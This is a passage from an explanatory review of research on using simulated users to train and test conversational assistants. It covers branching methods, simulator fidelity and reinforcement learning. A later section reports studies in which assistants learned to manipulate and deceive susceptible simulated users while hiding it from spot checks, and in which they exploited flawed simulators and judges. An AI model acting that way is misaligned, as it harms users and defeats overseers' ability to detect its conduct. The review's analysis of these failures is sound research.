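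The seeds came from an earlier pipeline with simulated users, and GPT-4.1 played the customers in the test, so the experiment involved no real customers. The results are good evidence that the method teaches tool use, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may differ from real deployments.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's answers instead of the assistant's messages. It trains an assistant to ask clarifying questions before a research agent spends half an hour writing a report. The method starts with 50 detailed research requests. A language model makes each request vague by removing the specifics, which become hidden intents. It derives further intents, such as a preferred angle on the topic, from the criteria for grading the report.

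The model then arranges possible questions in a graph, where an arrow from one question to another means the second makes sense only after the first is answered. Each question has several possible answers, and each answer starts a separate path. Following these paths turned the 50 requests into 371 intent trajectories, from which a language model wrote dialogues with 2,347 turns in total.

In another stage, the researchers cut these dialogues at various points and let the trained assistant continue with a simulated user. This exposes the assistant to the results of its own questions, including poor ones. The simulator first uses text similarity to flag repetitive or irrelevant questions, then answers only the rest normally.

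| Training | Intent precision | Intent recall | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.4% | 27.5% | 43.7 |
| Without the continued dialogues | 22.9% | 20.3% | 42.9 |
| Without the expansion from 50 requests | 5.8% | 5.3% | 39.6 |

Precision and recall measure how well the assistant's questions matched the hidden intents. The same research agent's reports scored 39.4 without any clarifying questions, so an assistant trained on the unexpanded data gave almost no benefit. The expansion also puts the questions in a sensible order, which the unexpanded data lacked, so the difference isn't due to quantity alone. The assistant scored the same on the fixed test dialogues whether or not its training included the continued dialogues. They helped only when a simulated user answered the assistant's questions, and no real users took part in these tests.

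In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated training data for an assistant that offers help, such as a reminder, without being asked. They drew 1,000 personas from a collection based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each. At suitable moments an assistant proposed help, and the simulated user said whether it was welcome, explained why and described the response they would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 examples, in which the simulator supplied the correct answer as well as the user's reaction.

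Five people gave 1,000 ratings to 600 of the examples. Of these ratings, 67 percent were "usable", 25 percent "borderline" and 8 percent "unusable". The simulated weeks contained too much work, which made up 24 percent of activities, compared with 6.5 percent in time-use data for similar people.

Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 clearly improved the fine-tuned model, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 did not. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the later personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. The results also depended on which model simulated the user. The assistant's decisions about when to step in were right 88 percent of the time with GPT-4.1, which had also generated the training data, but 55 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 percent with Llama 3.1 70B.

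In a 34-person study, participants preferred the trained and personalised assistant's response to a non-personalised one in 62 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. But the comparison covers the whole system, including a later stage that adapts to individual feedback, so it doesn't isolate the value of the simulated data.

*SIMTRACE* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to its logs. It takes real shopping sessions, removes identifying details and has a coding agent build a working copy of the shop. Another agent then browses the copy, using a real session as a guide. Before each click, a verifier checks that the action is possible, fits the original session and is plausible for a real shopper. This produced 1,513 synthetic sessions that a company can share more safely than its logs.

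These sessions train models of shoppers, not assistants. Adding the synthetic sessions to 50 real ones from another collection improved a model's accuracy at predicting the shopper's next action by 11 percent relative to the real sessions alone. The synthetic sessions alone were less useful than the 50 real ones. Following a real session keeps the behaviour realistic, but it prevents SimTrace from showing how the shopper would have reacted to a different shop or offer.

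### Choosing where to branch

Many turns are poor places to branch. For example, a different greeting rarely changes whether a customer accepts an offer, so continuations that branch at the greeting mostly repeat one another.

In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) developed DIVERT, a method for finding better points at which to branch conversations when testing assistants. It saves the complete state before each user turn, including the database and the assistant's memory. A language model reads the finished conversation and picks the user turn where a different message would change the assistant's behaviour most. The model then writes three alternative messages that should keep the user's goal, and the software continues from that turn with the one least similar in meaning to the original.

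In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no insurance on record. In the original conversation, the assistant follows the policy and doesn't cancel. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the assistant cancels the flight although the record still shows no insurance.

The researchers compared 12 full conversations per task with 8 full conversations and 4 branches:

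| Method | Failures per 100,000 assistant tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations only | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches at chosen turns, ordinary user messages | 15.1 | 75 |
| Branches with deliberately different messages | 15.8 | 80 |
| Branches with the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

Choosing the turn to branch from saves tokens because the software doesn't have to regenerate the start of the conversation, but uncovering failures in more tasks required deliberately different user messages. An LLM judge found that about 25 percent of these new messages missed the user's goal, compared with 28 percent of the simulator's ordinary messages. Branching therefore didn't make the simulator less faithful, although both rates are high for training data.

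To use this method for training, a developer would save the state before the assistant's turn and replace the assistant's message instead. The method's preference for unusual user messages would then make them too common in the training data. Suppose a simulator gives a common reply 80 percent of the time and a rare one 20 percent of the time, and the original reply was the common one. The least similar of three samples will be the rare reply $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49 percent, of the time. This helps a tester looking for failures, but an assistant trained on the same data would learn to respond as if the rare reply were more than twice as common as it is. The developer can avoid this by sampling replies normally or giving the rare ones less weight.

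### When the extended data teach the wrong action

In the earlier example of the invented computer shop, suppose the assistant has made a pushy offer in half of 1,000 logged conversations, chosen at random, and asked a question first in the other half. Real customers accept the pushy offer 30 percent of the time and the question-led one 50 percent of the time. The simulator is too agreeable, especially under pressure, and accepts the pushy offer 75 percent of the time and the question-led one 60 percent of the time. These numbers are made up for illustration and don't show whether real buyers resist pressure like this.

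The developer branches each conversation at the offer and simulates both versions once:

| | Pushy offer | Question-led offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the log | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Accepted in simulation | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Accepted in the combined data | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 850 of 1,500 (57%) |

The question has the higher estimated value in the log alone, but the pushy offer does in the combined data. A method that learns to choose the action with the higher estimated value will therefore train the assistant to make the pushy offer every time. Sales then fall from 40 to 30 percent of real conversations, although a test with the same simulator would show them rising from 67.5 to 75 percent.

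Preference pairs give a worse result. If the developer keeps simulated pairs in which exactly one of the two actions succeeds, the pushy offer wins in $0.75 \times 0.40$, or 30 percent, of cases and the question wins in $0.60 \times 0.25$, or 15 percent. Twice as many pairs therefore favor the pushy offer, which is the wrong action. With real customers, the question would win more than twice as often as the pushy offer.

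More simulation doesn't help, since it only estimates the wrong rates more precisely. If real conversations make up a share $w$ of the data, the question-led offer looks better only when

$$0.20\,w - 0.15\,(1-w) > 0,$$

which requires $w$ to be above 43 percent. In the table it is 33 percent, and in a data set extended to five times its original size, as in hindsight regeneration, it would be 20 percent.

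The mistake arises because the simulator overstates the two acceptance rates by different amounts. If it had overstated both by 25 points, giving 55 and 75 percent, the question would still have had the higher rate. Level fidelity is how closely a simulator matches how often real users do something, and effect fidelity is how closely it matches the change in their behaviour when the assistant changes its own. Choosing between two actions depends on effect fidelity.

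### Which filters can catch the error

Most filters examine one conversation at a time. They can remove a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a customer who starts writing like the assistant or, if the filter checks facts, a story like the one about Ahmad. They can't catch the computer shop's error, which is in how many simulated customers accept the pushy offer. Three in ten real customers accept it, so any single conversation in which a simulated customer does the same is believable, and even a careful human reader would keep it.

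Keeping only the highest-scoring conversations doesn't correct the error either, because the simulator's wrong acceptances all get the top score. Offline reinforcement learning usually includes pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. But here the simulation has supplied 1,000 examples of the pushy offer, so it looks well supported.

Replacing the simulator with a different model may show that the result is fragile, as it did in the 1,000-persona study, where the scores changed. But agreement between two simulators is only weak evidence that the result is sound, because language models tend to be too cooperative in the same way.

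Simulated customers accept 67.5 percent of offers and real ones accept 40 percent, so comparing the overall acceptance rate with the log would reveal an error. The obvious correction can hide it, however. If the developer adds sceptical customers until the overall rate is 40 percent, and acceptance of pushy and question-led offers falls in proportion, simulated customers will accept 44 percent of pushy offers and 36 percent of question-led ones. The overall rate will then match the log, but the simulator will still wrongly rank pushy offers above question-led ones.

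To check the simulator, the developer needs to compare acceptance rates separately for each action. The developer gives the simulator the real openings and the offers the assistant actually made, then compares its acceptances with those of the real customers. In this example, the simulator's acceptance rate would be 45 points too high for the pushy offer and 10 points too high for the question. A forward model fine-tuned on enough of these conversations might also learn the right rates directly.

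This comparison is straightforward only because the old assistant chose its offers at random. If it had been pushy mainly with customers who were already hesitating, the low acceptance rate in the log would partly reflect the customers rather than the offer. The developer would then have to compare customers who were similar before the offer, based on what the log records about them.

The check also needs logged examples of both actions. Developers usually extend a log to try messages that the old assistant never sent, so there are no real reactions to compare with the simulated ones. Before training on many simulated reactions, the developer can send the new message to a small group of real customers. With 100 randomly chosen customers per offer, a true difference of 20 points would show up clearly in most trials.

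## Training an assistant by reinforcement learning against a simulated user

In live training, the assistant holds new conversations with the simulator after every update to its weights. This lets it try replies that don't appear in any log and learn from the results. It can also find and exploit the simulator's faults, such as a tendency to give in too easily to pushy offers.

### The training loop

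One round of training goes as follows:

1. The software draws an intent, often from a logged conversation, and gives it to the simulator.
2. The assistant and the simulator hold several separate conversations about that intent.
3. A program or an LLM judge scores each conversation.
4. An algorithm such as GRPO adjusts the assistant's weights in favour of what it wrote in the better conversations.
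5. The next round starts with the updated assistant and new intents.

The simulator's weights normally stay fixed, and its messages don't count towards the assistant's loss.

Suh and colleagues used 64 intents per round, with five conversations about each. A full run of about 300 rounds produced roughly 100,000 conversations and took three days on eight GPUs. Only two of the GPUs trained the assistant, while two ran the simulated user and four ran a pair of LLM judges.

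The judges scored each conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10. They read the user's intent, so they could give a low score to a polite answer that missed what the user wanted.

GRPO compares conversations only within a group, which causes a problem if the simulated users in the group differ. Suppose an impatient user lowers any assistant's score by three points. If only one of five conversations has an impatient user, training will discourage whatever the assistant wrote in it, even if the replies were good. Suh and colleagues therefore gave every user in a group the same persona.

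### Dividing the reward among the turns

A single score for the whole conversation gives a well-chosen question and a pointless remark the same credit, so some methods score each reply separately.

*CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by having the simulator and the assistant continue the conversation from it several times. The average result becomes the reply's reward, so a clarifying question can earn a high reward even though it doesn't solve anything itself. This method requires more simulated conversation for each reply, and the reward depends on the simulator reacting to the question as a person would.

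*UserRL* (2025), from the team behind UserBench, studies ways of assigning credit to turns without these extra conversations. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, build on it and use a method called reward-to-go. Each reply gets the rewards that arrive from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$ is 0.8. If the only reward is 1, at the third reply, that reply gets 1, the second gets 0.8 and the first gets 0.64. Replies made after a reward get no credit for it. But a useless first reply still gets 0.64, and only comparison with other conversations can show that it was useless.

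### Changing only the simulator

To find out how much the simulator matters, Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant against four different simulators and kept everything else the same. The assistant was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and all four simulators used the 14-billion-parameter version.

The first simulator was a prompted one that wrote all the user's messages. Its prompt, taken from CollabLLM, told it to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The second used the same prompt but started each conversation with a real person's opening message from WildChat. The third also varied the persona, using difficult behaviours like those Shim and colleagues studied. The fourth was the simulator that Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned on WildChat, and it also started from real opening messages.

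They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant reads a real conversation and writes only the final reply. Each conversation has its own checklist, with 11 items on average. Three LLM judges, none of which had any part in the training, vote on whether the reply meets each item. The assistant whose reply meets more items wins, and a tie counts as half a win.

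| What the assistant trained with | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 51.1% |
| Prompted simulator | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Prompted simulator, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompted simulator, real openings and varied personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Simulator trained on WildChat, real openings | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Logged conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

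The trained simulator produced the best assistant, 7.9 points ahead of the one trained with the plain prompted simulator, but 3 of those points came from using real opening messages. The improvement was largest in creative writing, role play and editing. In maths and coding, the assistants trained with these two simulators did not differ significantly. The simulators ranked in the same order when used to train a smaller assistant with 1.5 billion parameters.

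The last row of the table weakens the case for live simulation. The assistant in that row was trained by writing single replies to real logged conversations, with the same judges scoring each reply. It did as well on WildBench as the best simulator-trained assistant. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench suits this method because the test also uses single replies to fixed conversations. In whole conversations with simulated users, the simulator-trained assistant had a modest advantage of 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Nobody compared the two assistants in conversations with real people.

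Larger simulator models produced better assistants when the simulator was trained, but not when it was prompted. When the prompted persona simulator ran on newer Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained against it met 57.5 and 59.2 percent of the checklist items, not significantly different from the original 57.7. With trained simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, assistants met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent, with most of the gain coming between 14 and 32 billion.

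### Unfamiliar simulators and real people

Suh and colleagues then paired the assistants with simulators they had not trained against. One of these came from later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The scores come from the same judges that supplied the training reward, rescaled to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the plain prompted simulator | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
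|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator from later WildChat logs | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the prompted simulator would see two equally good assistants. The difference appears when the simulated user changes.

The researchers also recruited 283 people for a writing study. Each participant had to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and picked a topic that suited them. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.

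| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain prompted simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator vs the plain prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

For these people, the assistant trained against the prompted simulator was not detectably better than the untrained one, although the judges had scored it 12 points higher even when the WildChat simulator played the user. The judges may have rewarded improvements that people didn't notice or didn't want. Testing with a different simulator exposed part of the problem but did not predict that the benefit would disappear.

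Participants described the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, though some found its replies too long or too literary. They preferred it to the untrained assistant 58 percent of the time, a real but moderate preference.

The human study supports a narrower conclusion than the full set of experiments. It compared the WildChat simulator only with the weakest prompted one, so the result combines the effects of fine-tuning and real opening messages. It also covered only writing, where the differences on WildBench were largest. Because both assistants replied within the same conversation, the study measured which replies people preferred at each turn, not whether using one assistant throughout would produce a better text.

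### A user who is too predictable

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to how predictable prompted simulators are. Given the same conversation and the same reply from the assistant, such a simulator tends to respond in much the same way each time, so in decision-process terms the user is a nearly deterministic transition function. The assistant then practises on only a small part of the range of conversations it will have with people, who may rephrase a request confusingly, skip a step or get annoyed.

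For example, a simulated user might respond to nearly every first draft with a clear list of changes. An assistant could learn to produce a quick draft and wait for the list. A real user might write only "hmm, not really", and the assistant would not have learned in training what to do next.

A comparison of two assistants supports this explanation. One was trained with the WildChat simulator, and the other with a prompted simulator that used real openings. The gap between them grew over the conversation when the WildChat simulator played the user, but stayed roughly constant when the prompted simulator did. This is what one would expect if unfamiliar messages lead the assistant into situations it handles worse and worse.

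But predictability may be only part of the cause. Adding personas to the prompted simulator made its users more varied, yet the resulting assistant beat the one trained without personas in only 51 percent of comparisons, within the margin of error. The kind of variety probably matters more than the amount. Suh and colleagues compared the simulators' messages with real ones and found that simulators that matched people in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation generally produced better assistants. Matching people's capitalization or word length was not linked to better assistants.

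The assistants were small by current standards, and the conversations were in English with at most five user turns. A much stronger assistant might already cope with confusing users and gain less from practising with them.

A trained simulator's difficulty with replies unlike those in its logs can also get worse during live training, because the assistant's writing gradually changes. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's unrealistic responses. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from later turns of real conversations and simulating only a few more, but a short simulation may end before a good clarifying question has improved the conversation. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations with people, which requires some of the data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

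### Building a simulator for training

The largest prompted simulator in those experiments had 32 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might have done better. In *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained one assistant against a 9-billion-parameter simulator they had built and another against such a model, GPT-5.5.

The simulator, also called MIMESIS, was trained in three stages. It first learned to write the next human message from 21.2 million examples, and then to write a private thought before each message, using ThoughtTrace conversations in which people had noted their own thoughts. Finally, it was trained on 24 simulation tasks together by reinforcement learning.

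The second stage restored the reasoning and accuracy that the model had lost in the first. On one test, the underlying model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering and got 61 percent of the questions right. After learning from messages alone, it wrote 56 words and got 26 percent right. Reinforcement learning without the private thoughts raised its accuracy to only 36 percent and reduced its reasoning to a single word. The finished simulator, which had learned from people's thoughts, wrote 583 words and got 63 percent right.

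One of the 24 tasks teaches the simulator to be difficult in realistic ways. GPT-5.6 went through the ThoughtTrace conversations looking for uncooperative behaviour and sorted what it found into 13 kinds. The user may

- judge an answer by a standard they never stated
- add requirements after the assistant has made progress
- refuse to answer a clarifying question, or answer only part of it
- keep asking for something the assistant has explained is impossible
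- leave out information and then blame the assistant for not guessing it
- switch to another goal before finishing the first
- add restrictions that rule out the proposed solution
- treat a false claim as an established fact
- show impatience without saying what is wrong
- abandon a request before it is resolved
- contradict themselves without noticing
- put too many demands into one message
- belittle the assistant or act entitled.

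Unstated standards were the most common, at 41 percent of instances. Since the search was for uncooperative behaviour, the figures don't measure how common it is among users in general.

The simulator practises these behaviours as a customer talking to a fixed support assistant. An LLM judge scores whether the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at a suitable moment ($p$), how natural the conversation is ($n$) and whether it fits the facts of the case ($c$). The reward is

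$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5},$$

and it is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of showing it. At first, 41 percent of the conversations had this fault, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". It largely disappeared within 50 training steps. A third of the practice cases had no assigned behaviour, so that the simulator would not become difficult all the time.

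The weight on the facts of the case is small. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a conversation that ignores them but gets full marks for everything else still earns 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee a plausible or solvable task.

MIMESIS can also exaggerate a trait. In one retail case, the instruction described a private person reluctant to share information. The real participant asked why the shop needed a name and zip code, then gave both. The user simulated by MIMESIS kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. An assistant in training would get a low reward for such a conversation, whatever it wrote. Even so, in customer-service tests with a fixed assistant, MIMESIS came closer than GPT-5.5 to the success rates seen with real users.

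### Training against MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and trained Qwen3 8B as the assistant for 100 steps. Training covered five kinds of task, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion, and testing added three more. In the tests, nine models not used in training simulated the users. Five were general models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and four were specialised simulators, including HumanLM.

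Averaged over the nine test users, the assistant's combined score rose from about 18.5 before training to 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. The MIMESIS-trained assistant did better with all nine users. Although GPT-5.5 is a much more capable model, it was less useful for training than a small model trained on human conversations, which agrees with the results of Suh and colleagues. But training with the prompted simulator still produced more than two-thirds of the gain from training with MIMESIS, whereas in the earlier human study it produced no improvement that people could detect.

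The researchers also used the simulated user's private thoughts to coach the assistant. After a conversation, a coaching model reads one of the assistant's replies, the simulated user's unspoken reaction and the user's next message. It then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. In one example, the assistant was supposed to argue against mandatory climate disclosure but kept supporting it, and the simulated user privately thought the assistant was repeating itself. The coaching model suggested acknowledging the value of transparency and asking whether transparency requires a law.

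The assistant doesn't write a new reply. Instead, a copy of it reads the note and recalculates how likely each word (more precisely, each token) of the original reply is. If $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one, the word gets the weight

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5\Delta}}.$$

A word that becomes twice as likely with the note gets a weight of 0.97. One that becomes half as likely gets 0.03, and one the note doesn't affect gets 0.5. Training then reinforces each word according to its weight, in addition to the ordinary update from the task reward. The original reply thus gets feedback on every word, whereas the task reward is only a number. After training, the assistant uses only the visible conversation.

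Coaching raised the combined score from 29.5 to 31.1, again with all nine test users, although the gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. Averaging the published scores for individual tasks gives a less uniform picture:

| Task | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Customer service | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
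| Finding a hidden rule | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Persuasion | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

The choice of simulator made little difference to the assistant's performance in travel planning or customer service, although a realistic user might be expected to matter most there. It made a large difference in finding a hidden rule, a task more like a puzzle than an ordinary conversation. In persuasion, training with GPT-5.5 as the simulator made the assistant worse, while training with MIMESIS left its performance about the same.

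The persuasion average leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the role on all 672 turns the researchers examined. The software recorded each refusal as an unpersuaded user, so every assistant scored zero with it. The average also hides large differences between the other test users. After training, the coached assistant's score rose from 58 to 69 with GPT-5.6 but fell from 55 to 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. What the assistant learned about persuading one simulated user evidently didn't apply to another.

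Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether these results transfer to human users. Testing with nine simulated users gives better evidence than testing with one, but all nine are language models and may share the same faults. In the human study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with a prompted simulator also did better with simulators not used in its training, but people saw no improvement.

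### When simulated approval is the reward

If the reward is the simulated user's satisfaction, the assistant can raise it by helping the user or by manipulating the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants on feedback from simulated users, and the assistants learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

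Even if users who reward manipulation are rare, their rarity gives little protection against an assistant learning to manipulate them. Suppose an assistant talks five times to the same lonely user. In four conversations it gives honest advice and gets a rating of 6. In the fifth it tells the user that their friends don't deserve them, and gets a 9. The mean is 6.6 and the standard deviation 1.2, so GRPO scores the manipulative conversation at +2 and the honest ones at −0.5. Each group of conversations with such a user therefore pushes the assistant towards manipulation, and conversations with other users don't counteract this as long as the assistant can tell the two kinds of user apart.

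Suh and colleagues took the reward from judges instead of the simulated user, and tested the assistant with different judges. This makes it harder for the assistant to raise its reward by flattering the user, but it can still learn to produce what the training judges score highly, as the gap between their scores and people's preferences suggests.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, describe a related fault in which prompted simulators accept wrong answers or give away the right one. An assistant can learn to exploit both behaviours. To address this, they "calibrate" the simulator by fine-tuning it on users' turns before live training begins.

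They also derive a limit on how much a faulty simulator can mislead a developer. Let $\delta_i$ be the average difference between the probabilities that the simulator and a real user give to the next message at turn $i$. For an assistant with a fixed policy, a conversation of $H$ turns and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ per turn, the total expected reward with real users and with the simulator differ by

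$$|J_{real} - J_{sim}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

An early error matters more because it affects every later turn. If the error is the same at every turn, doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the limit. This is a worst case, and it assumes a reward at every turn. With a single reward at the end, as in the paper's experiments, the limit only doubles by the same reasoning.

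The experiments used Gemma 3 4B as the assistant and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulator, for up to seven rounds of conversation:

| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Live, prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Live, calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

BLEU measures how much of the final document's wording matches a reference version. Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it was without training, and increased the assistant's output from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. Calibrating the simulator prevented this. The other advantages of calibration are less certain because scores overlap across repeated runs, both between the two simulators in maths and between the calibrated simulator and the fixed conversations in editing.

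The paper presents calibration as alignment with human behaviour, but Qwen3-235B, playing the user, wrote the "human" turns. The same model played the user in the tests and judged the maths answers. The results therefore show only that an assistant does better when the simulated user in training resembles the one in testing. The 283-person study is much better evidence that calibration prepares an assistant for people.

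The experiments based the reward on a comparison of the final document or answer with the correct one, not on the simulator's approval, so flattering the simulator did not by itself increase the reward. An assistant could still increase its reward by getting the simulator to reveal the correct answer, which the simulator had access to.

Calibration on real conversations should help when a simulator approves of things that people would reject. But some real users respond well to flattery or to bad advice that agrees with them, and an accurate simulator would reproduce this. An assistant rewarded for the simulator's approval would then learn manipulation that works on real people. Preventing that requires a reward that measures whether the user is better off. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

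## Measuring how closely simulated conversations resemble real ones

Researchers compare single simulated messages with real ones, compare whole collections of simulated and real conversations, or train a detector to tell real users from simulated ones. A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. Even a simulator that does well on all of them may react to a new assistant in a way that people would not.

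### Predicting the next message

In a same-prefix comparison, researchers give the simulator the start of a real conversation, have it generate the next user message, and compare that message with the one the real user wrote.

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, ran a large early comparison of simulated and real conversations. They gave nine language models a WildChat user's opening message and the chatbot's answer. Each model then wrote the user's second message or predicted that the user would leave. Each model did this for 2,000 English conversations with each of 46 prompts, for a total of 828,000 attempts.

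The researchers measured 21 properties, such as length, politeness and typing errors, and correlated the simulated messages with the real ones. The correlations were low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.11 for length depending on the model. The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The best prompt, which told the model to be brief and casual and not to thank ChatGPT, produced a correlation of 0.21 for length. The worst, which asked the model to imagine itself in a play and then in a novel set in the 1800s, produced a correlation of 0.02.

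Twelve of the researchers then tried the task themselves, and on many measures they did little better than the simulators. Their correlation was 0.17 for length and about zero for overall meaning. A low score therefore doesn't show that a simulator is unlike a person, because many different messages would be natural at that point in the conversation and the log contains only one.

The people were much better than the models at predicting when a user would leave. Their F1 score was 0.60, while the models scored between 0.02 and 0.21 because they nearly always continued the conversation. Since people could do the task, the models' low scores reflect a fault in the simulators.

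The correlations can also miss consistent errors. If every simulated message were three times as long as the real one, the correlation for length would still be perfect. As with perplexity, the simulator never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes.

Average scores also hide differences between users. Simulators came closer to the real user when the opening message was long, polite and free of typing errors, which is how language models write. They were worst at representing terse and careless writers.

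### Comparing whole populations

Even if nobody can predict a particular person's next message, a simulator can still produce the same mix of behaviour as a large group of people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested this for 24 simulators, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. Each simulator received the goals of the real users and pursued them with a Qwen3.5 assistant. The comparison then has four steps:

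1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation: what they ask for, how they respond to answers, when they supply background, how they write, and what kind of move each message makes.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated descriptions into 500 groups.
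4. The researchers calculate the share of real and of simulated conversations in each group, and measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.

When the researchers compared the conversations directly, without the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users because the conversations were about the same subjects.

Here is an invented example with three groups and two simulators:

| Group | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B | Half A, half B |
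|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short orders | 50% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Long, polite requests | 20% | 60% | 0% | 30% |

Let $P$ be the real shares, $Q$ the simulated ones and $M$ their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$JS = \tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

For simulator A, $M$ is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The middle group contributes nothing because its shares are equal, which leaves

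$$\tfrac12\Big(0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4}\Big) + \tfrac12\Big(0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} + 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.4}\Big) = 0.125.$$

The divergence is 0 for identical populations and 0.69 for populations with no group in common. For simulator B, it is 0.078. If a developer picks simulator A or B at random for each conversation, the divergence falls to 0.008, because A writes too few short orders and B writes too many.

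The value also depends on the number of groups and the base of the logarithm, so the published figures are best compared with one another:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
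| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b combined | 0.257 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 combined | 0.346 | 0.572 |

The gap was wider in writing than in coding for every simulator. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. UserLM-8b's training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test conversations, which makes its writing result less impressive.

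Combining simulators improved the match with people only a little, and sometimes made it worse. Unlike A and B, real simulators rarely make opposite mistakes. In 30 percent of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far lower than between any simulator and people. A developer who tests an assistant with five prompted models may therefore get much less variety than from five different users.

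The groups also show what kind of behaviour is missing. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and pointed out errors about as often as people did, but it wrote too few terse, businesslike messages and too many greetings, thanks and farewells.

To check the grouping, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 87 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. But they read only the descriptions, not the conversations, so the check doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate.

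Part of the gap may also come from the assistants, since the real users talked to older ChatGPT models and the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. Real people might have behaved differently with Qwen3.5. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't account for this, because both groups used ChatGPT.

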